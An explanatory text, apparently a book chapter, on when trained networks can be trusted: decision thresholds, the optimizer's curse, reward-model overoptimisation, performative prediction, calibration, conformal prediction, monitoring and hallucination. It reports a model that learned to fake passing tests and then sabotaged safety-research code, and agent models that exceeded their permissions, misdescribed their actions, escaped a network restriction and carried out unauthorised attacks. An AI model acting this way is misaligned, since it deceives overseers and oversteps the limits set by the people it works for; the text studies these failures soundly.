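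The effect also occurs without deliberately harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic report on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a test program report success without solving the problem. When they then gave it work on a safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. As with the computer-security class, a sentence of context changed how the behaviour generalised. If the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

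## Why is a good predictor not yet a good decision-maker?

Even if a network predicts as accurately for new patients as for those in its training data, a hospital still has to decide whom to treat. That decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and how the treatment would affect the patient, and the hospital can't determine either from a low average error.

### The probability at which to act

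Let p be the network's probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs c_false. Leaving an ill patient untreated is a missed case and costs c_missed. Both costs are relative to the right decision for the same patient. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) × c_false, and the expected cost of not treating is p × c_missed, so the doctor should treat when

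p > c_false / (c_false + c_missed).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for treating something as a case is a probability of 50%. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule for any number of classes, which is to use the classifier's probabilities to choose the class with the lowest expected harm.

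With a threshold of 1%, the network has to distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%. Take 10,000 patients with similar records, of whom 200 have the disease. If one network gives them all 2%, the doctor treats everyone, and the 9,800 false alarms add up to a loss of 9,800 units. If another gives them all 0.5%, she treats nobody, and the 200 missed cases add up to a loss of 19,800 units. The second loss is about twice the first, but the usual measures barely separate the two networks. Both are 98% accurate, because they rate "no disease" as more likely for every patient, and their Brier scores differ by only 0.0002.

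The threshold is therefore only as good as the network's calibration near that probability. The calculation also assumes that treatment doesn't change the outcome being predicted, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a forecast of who will die.

### The optimizer's curse

Many decisions involve predicting the value of a large number of options and choosing the one with the highest prediction, as a chemist might with candidate drugs. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than predicted, even if the estimate for each option is right on average.

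Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and each estimate is 0 plus an independent error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let F(v) be the probability that one estimate is below v, and f(v) the height of the bell curve at v. All n estimates are below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, so the highest estimate has an average of

∫ v × n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv.

| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
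|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Every option is worth 0, so the highest estimate is entirely error. For large n, this error grows roughly in proportion to √(log n).

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for options that differ in value. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's averages zero or more.

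The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in true value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 on average. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error had produced 0.22 in the original article. Errors that all the estimates share do less harm because they don't change which option ranks highest.

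*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the choice itself may be good. This is right if all the estimates are equally reliable, but if some are noisier than others, the choice can suffer too. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Smith and Winkler would combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. This multiplies A's estimate by 1/(1 + 2²), which gives 0.6, and B's by 1/(1 + 0.5²), which gives 1.2. B is therefore the better choice, although A's original estimate was twice as high. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker needs to know the probability distributions, and it is unclear where she would get them.

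A trained network's errors tend to be largest where it had few examples, and usually nobody knows how large they are. A search for the decision with the highest predicted value is likely to end at one whose prediction is too high. The risk under μ, the source of the training data, is a poor guide to the error there, because the search causes a distribution shift by selecting inputs that μ rarely produces.

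### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models routinely do this kind of search. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network (the reward model) to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model must be reliable on the answers this optimisation leads to, as well as predict the existing choices.

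*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect predictor of human judgements. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

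They used two methods. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities of answers. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

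best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at about n = 150, and the answer chosen from 24 million would be no better than the first one sampled. The proxy score would keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. Larger reward models had smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer.

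On individual questions, the gold score changed less regularly as the number of samples grew. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

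The optimizer's curse explains only part of the curve. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

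A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the rise and fall. A model gives three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the score for a misleading feature. Suppose this score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Under the original model's probabilities, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward looks sound. Optimisation multiplies each probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, with a smaller λ meaning more optimisation pressure.

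| Optimisation | Share of the worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild pressure mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Strong pressure finds the rare answer that the reward overrates.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted well there, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true reward eventually fell as n increased, and that favouring high-scoring answers at random, instead of always taking the top one, reduced the damage.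 In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard reward model had the highest final proxy scores of the three compared and the lowest gold scores.

Collecting new human judgements during training also helps. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao's curve predicts that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

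Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the true rewards of all these answers could do no better than take the best of them, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log 2pM). The calculation behind the optimizer's curse therefore also limits the real gain.

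To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Over this 500-fold range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, whereas M explained 57.1%. But log M did almost as well for that proxy (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels contained noise. The theory also treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but reward models are useful because they generalise from one answer to another. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence that the peak gold score grows very slowly with more data than that the theory correctly explains why.

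All these experiments, except the one that trained directly on comparisons, used a gold model in place of people. People can also prefer an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out this further source of error.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death.

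The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated these patients intensively, and the patients died less often than others did. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had kept them alive. A neural network was more accurate than the readable rules, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

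Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die. A network that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is correct, and a test on held-out records will confirm it. What the network has estimated is

P(death | record),

the death rate among patients with such a record under the treatment that doctors used to choose. The hospital needs

P(death | record, do(send home)),

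where "do" means that somebody imposes the action, whatever the doctors would have chosen. The first is 5% and the second is 20%. More records of the same kind would not reveal the second figure, because hardly any asthma patients in them went home. As in the example of the hospital that had treated only adults, the same records are compatible with very different answers.

When an action can affect the outcome, a doctor should compare the expected loss under each available action, instead of comparing one predicted risk with a threshold. The patients at highest risk are not always those whom treatment helps most, since some will die whatever the hospital does. Some researchers hope that training methods designed to learn causes will supply estimates of what would happen under each action, but any such method needs experiments or further assumptions.

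### When predictions change the outcomes

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictor as an intervention, because the prediction can affect the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as performative prediction. The data distribution depends on the network f in use, so we can write it as D(f). The performative risk of f is its average loss on the data that its own use produces, and f is performatively optimal if no other function in the class has a lower risk. A predictor is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged, because it already fits the outcomes that follow from acting on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point.

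Take a bank that charges a higher interest rate when its network predicts a higher probability of default. Higher payments cause more defaults. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 4% of the time at the basic rate, and that a prediction of p changes this to

q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p.

The bank first trains its network on loans made at the basic interest rate, so the network predicts that 4% of the group will default. The bank raises the group's interest rate accordingly, and 6.4% default. After retraining, the network predicts 6.4%, the bank raises the rate again, and 7.8% default. The predictions eventually settle at 10%, because a prediction of 10% leads the bank to set a rate at which 10% default. The network is then perfectly calibrated for the group, and the bank could cite the default rate as proof that the borrowers were risky all along, even though the increase in the interest rate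 accounts for six of the ten percentage points.

The stable prediction doesn't even minimise squared error. With that loss, the performative risk is q(1 − q) + (q − p)², which is 0.09 at p = 0.10. If the network predicted 0 for everyone, 4% would default and the performative risk would be 0.04, although the prediction would be slightly too low. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about and still have the greatest possible performative risk.

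Low performative risk is not a sensible goal by itself either, because a bank whose terms drove every borrower to default could predict the outcome perfectly. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that the right response to performativity is continuous involvement by institutions, not a search for an equilibrium. The lending example supports the objection to seeking an equilibrium, but it also shows why the mathematics is useful. From records at the stable point alone, the bank could not learn that a lower interest rate would have prevented most of the defaults. It would have to vary the rate to find out.

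The bank also never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid, so a network that wrongly rejects a whole group gets no data that could correct the error.

### Agents and the limits of a task

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. Its earlier actions affect its later inputs, and it can reach situations that its developers never tested. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to act beyond what it had permission to do, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

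The model had also become more capable at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it gave up less often before finishing, but in some cases used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within the permitted scope. A score for completed tasks would not measure whether the model stayed within that scope.

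None of these reports shows that a failure of generalisation was the cause, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate. The model may have learned to respect limits in training but failed to do so in new situations, in which case more varied examples might help. Or training may have rewarded persistence so strongly that the model overstepped its limits on familiar tasks too, which would require a different reward to fix.

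Other incidents in 2026 involved different models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

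The UK's AI Security Institute has published more detailed measurements for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the institute noted that signs of a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway. It is uncertain whether that reasoning reflects how the model made its choice. If it does, the model had recognised the limit in those runs, and better recognition of unfamiliar cases would not have prevented the attack.

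## Can a network tell when its answer should not be trusted?

A wrong answer does less harm if somebody knows to doubt it before acting on it. A doctor can then order another test, and a software agent can stop and ask for permission. Classifiers and language models attach a probability to each possible answer, and any rule for acting only above a certain probability depends on those probabilities being roughly accurate.

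### Measuring calibration

Suppose a network predicts the probability that each of 1,000 patients has a disease, and the hospital later finds out who had it. To check the network's calibration, we sort the patients into ten bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its patients who had the disease.

| Stated probability | Patients | Average stated | Share who were ill | Gap (points) |
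|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 300 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 10–20% | 150 | 15% | 14% | 1 |
| 20–30% | 100 | 25% | 22% | 3 |
| 30–40% | 80 | 35% | 30% | 5 |
| 40–50% | 70 | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| 50–60% | 60 | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| 70–80% | 50 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 90–100% | 80 | 95% | 75% | 20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. Here it is 6 percentage points, although the network overstates the risk by 20 points for the patients it rates most likely to be ill. Chance also adds to the ECE. In a bin of 50 patients, an observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a perfectly calibrated network would show some error. A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. In this example 29.2% of the patients were ill, so a network that gave every patient a 29.2%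 risk would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between them.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the accurate image networks of the time were overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out examples, before converting them into probabilities. The order of the answers doesn't change. Temperature scaling works well for new inputs from the same source, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) showed that calibration worsened as test images became more corrupted. Some newer network designs stay better calibrated, but no design can do so under every shift. The network in the earlier influenza example was calibrated in autumn, and during the winter epidemic it gave patients with a fever far too low a probability of having influenza.

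The first stage of a language model's training favours calibration. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one of two possible answers, and that answer is right only 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76, and would fall to 0.61 if it gave 70% instead, so training tends to correct the overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. It also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

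Training on human preferences can reward answers for sounding sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After preference training, the models' overconfidence, measured as the average probability they gave their chosen option minus their accuracy, was 9.3 points higher than before. Some of this overconfidence may be easy to correct, since Moon cites an earlier study in which adjusting a single temperature parameter restored the calibration of models trained on human feedback.

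A model that is well calibrated on average can still be confidently wrong about particular inputs. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They proved that if a transformer of a common type confidently copies one string correctly at every length, then at great enough lengths it copies some other strings wrongly. They tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. Changing one token in a very long string hardly affects the network's output probabilities, so the model tends to write all zeros in both cases, with nearly the same confidence. They saw this trend in a small transformer and in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

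### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It does not need calibrated probabilities. The split version uses a trained network and a separate collection of labelled cases, called the calibration cases.

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration cases and accepts a 10% error rate. For each case, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means the network did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 15% to be included. A patient with 60% for influenza, 25% for a cold and 15% spread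 over several rarer diseases would get the set "influenza or a cold".

This works because, when the same-source condition holds, the 999 calibration cases and the new patient's case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Without ties, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. For n calibration cases and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

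This proof doesn't depend on the network's quality, so a poor network has the same guarantee but produces larger prediction sets. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. For any particular sample of 999 cases, the true coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, so it no longer holds when the source of the cases changes. If a new scanner makes the network give lower probabilities to the right diagnoses, the old cut-off will exclude more of them, but the software will still report 90% coverage.

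The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. If a group makes up 1% of cases, the sets could miss the right answer for all of them and still reach 90% overall, as long as they covered 90.9% of everyone else. Sets with a single answer may also be right less than 90% of the time. The hospital can calibrate separately for a group it has identified in advance, but 999 cases will include only about ten from a group of this size. With ten cases, the cut-off is the largest of their scores. With fewer than nine, a set must contain every possible answer to carry the guarantee.

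*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a stronger guarantee, which covers each answer separately. The learner considers every function in its class that fits the training data exactly. It answers where they all agree and abstains elsewhere. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, "at least one" and "exactly one" both fit the data, so the learner would abstain when both features are present. If the true rule is in the class, every answer the learner gives is correct, even after a distribution shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can answer on more inputs.

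They show that the learner can answer often when, for example, the boundary is a straight line and the data are well behaved. But large networks can fit any labels, so networks that fit the same training data can disagree about every new input, and the learner would always abstain. Any method that lets a large network answer must therefore accept some risk of error or make further assumptions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

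A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input for familiarity and flags those that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the network gives any answer. This score can fail badly on inputs far from the training data. In the pump example, the network's output for a pump 10 units hotter and shakier than normal was 19, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of pump failure above 99.9999%. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples, or suppress unusually strong activity before computing the score.

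Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no learner trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every source of unfamiliar inputs. The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a network sorts apples from pears, and a tenth of its training pictures show blurred green fruit. Later the orchard also sends quinces. The detector should flag blurred green pictures if there are many quinces and they look like that, but accept those pictures if quinces look like nothing in the training data. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from them which policy is right. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, so a detector can still work well for a restricted range of unfamiliar inputs.

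*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested many researchers' assumption that more accurate networks are also better at detecting unfamiliar images. It compared 56 copies of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. It applied 21 detectors to each copy, using eight collections of unfamiliar images that ranged from animals resembling ImageNet classes to handwritten digits. It measured detection by AUC, which here shows how well a detector's scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

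Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, 76.19%, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most networks in the lower range had been trained to resist deliberately altered images, so the rise may partly reflect that kind of training rather than accuracy. The decline was pronounced for two detectors that adjust internal activity, while one detector showed no decline.

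Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques such as blending pairs of images. These techniques raise accuracy but compress the network's internal features, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The study covers only one network design, and its unfamiliar images all come from classes absent from the training data. But it still shows that a developer who improves a network's accuracy has to test its detector again.

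Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs will raise mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 images, it will flag about 500 familiar ones and about 9 unfamiliar ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images will be unfamiliar.

### Monitoring a network without labels

Hospitals can also check whole batches of inputs for changes, since a batch gives much more evidence than a single case. Many changes are harmless, however, and staff will soon ignore a monitor that reacts to all of them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method designed to react only when accuracy is likely to have fallen.

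D3M relies on underspecification: it takes disagreement about new inputs, among networks that fit the old data equally well, as a warning sign. Training many networks would be expensive, so D3M trains one network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. The average over this range supplies the network's normal answers, and random draws from it supply alternative ones. Monitoring then has three steps:

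1. Before deployment, the developers draw many batches of held-out inputs from the old source. For each batch, they generate several sets of alternative answers and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the normal answers.
2. During use, they compute the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
3. They raise an alarm if the new maximum is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

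If nothing has changed, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, for much the same reason as in conformal prediction. Even at a 5% rate, a hospital that checks weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M raised an alarm, then the share for Detectron, an older method that needs the original training data and further training during use.

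| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% / 24% | 25% / 57% | 69% / 82% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 40% / 37% | 45% / 54% | 74% / 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% / 97% | 93% / 100% | 99% / 96% |

D3M is easier to run but usually somewhat less sensitive. Its results also varied widely on the heart data, where the detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

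A larger test used a network that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. When the team trained the network on records from before 2018, it lost little accuracy on records from later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients to the test data, its accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and the competing methods all detected the change.

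The theory covers an idealised version of D3M for yes-or-no questions. It limits false alarms even when the inputs have changed, provided that the change is harmless in a specific sense: no alternative function that is accurate enough on the old source disagrees with the network more often on the new source than on the old. The false-alarm rate is then at most the chosen rate α plus a term of the order of

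e^(d − nε₀²),

where n is the number of training examples, d the VC dimension and ε₀ a safety margin on the training error. With ε₀ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of a million, this term becomes small only when n exceeds about 400 million, leaving out constants. The limit is therefore more useful for simple models than for large networks.

D3M can also miss harmful changes. If the network was already inaccurate, acceptable alternatives may disagree with it at least as much on the old inputs as on the new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then at most on the order of α, however many inputs the monitor collects. They also assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Like the testable learners described earlier, D3M cannot detect a new definition of a disease if the patients' records still look the same.

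### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but it often invents an answer instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

According to Kalai and colleagues, false answers originate in the first stage of training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its data. Alan Turing's method uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

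Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores more on average than abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six right and scores 76, so it ranks higher despite giving 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

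Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). The guessing model in the example would now score 76 − 72 = 4, and the abstaining one would still score 70. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

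One objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must give wrong answers to some inputs.

That proof counts any difference from the true answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word only for false statements, and by that definition a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

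A more serious objection is that test scores are only one cause of guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes it to preference training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues show which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from developers pursuing high scores.

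Stating a threshold may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested stated thresholds on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. According to Moon's summary, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that always abstains.

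Moon then examined 12 versions of small open models in more detail. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording had far more effect than the threshold. The models did little better when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct and they only had to compare it with the threshold. Difficulty in estimating that probability was therefore not the only problem.

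Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, by withholding any answer whose confidence is too low. In Moon's tests, this worked better than the added line at a threshold of 50% when the confidence scores had been calibrated on the same questions, but worse at 75% when they had been calibrated on a different set. Models can also be trained to abstain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters learned to do this on short factual questions using their own token probabilities, and were not detectably worse than models trained on labelled answers. Neither study shows how well the largest models could learn to follow a stated threshold.

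### When someone must still decide

An abstention scores zero in these tests, but in a hospital the patient still needs treatment. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and a network gets 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%. If it abstains on the hard cases, the error rate among its answers falls to 5%, but doctors must now decide the hard cases. If they get 25% of them wrong, the hospital's overall error rate is 9%. If they are rushed and get 35% wrong, it is 11%, which is higher than if the network had answered every case.

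The right threshold for abstaining depends on who or what takes over, how long the handover takes and how much harm the delay does. If a chatbot declines to name a birthday, the user has to do a short search. A self-driving car cannot stop steering while it is moving, so it has to abstain by braking or by handing control to a driver who may not be paying attention.

Abstentions also tend to cluster. A hospital may have enough doctors to review the 20 cases in 100 on which its network normally abstains. If a new scanner makes every image unfamiliar, a cautious network will abstain on all 100, and the hospital will immediately need five times as many reviews.

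## Can a network's behaviour be proved or its answers checked?

A network that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can still be confidently wrong about inputs that look ordinary. Anyone who knows an image network's weights can usually construct such an input. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and a similar calculation shows how the loss changes with each pixel. An attacker can then change every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The result is called an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but makes the network give a wrong answer.

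Tiny changes have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Raising each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowering it by 0.01 where the weight is negative increases the output by 1. Raising or lowering each value by 0.01 at random typically changes the output by only 0.01, so testers who add random noise would almost never find the attacker's image.

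### Squiggly boundaries or fragile features

The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares several explanations of adversarial examples. In 2018 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, so that a powerful search could always find inputs that look typical but that the network gets wrong. An adversarial example made for one network often works on others, sometimes producing the same wrong answer. This suggests that the squiggles are not accidents of training, because if they were, each network should have its own.

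Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that help to predict an image's class but that a small change to the image can reverse. For example, a fine pattern of pixels may help to distinguish birds from bicycles even though people don't notice it. To test this, they trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as photographs of birds altered so that another network classified them as bicycles, and labelled "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class.

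Fragile features do not explain every case. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary, an ellipsoid, was in the wrong place along most of its axes.

A formula shows how both can be true. Suppose the network answers "outer" when

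Σ αᵢxᵢ² > 1.

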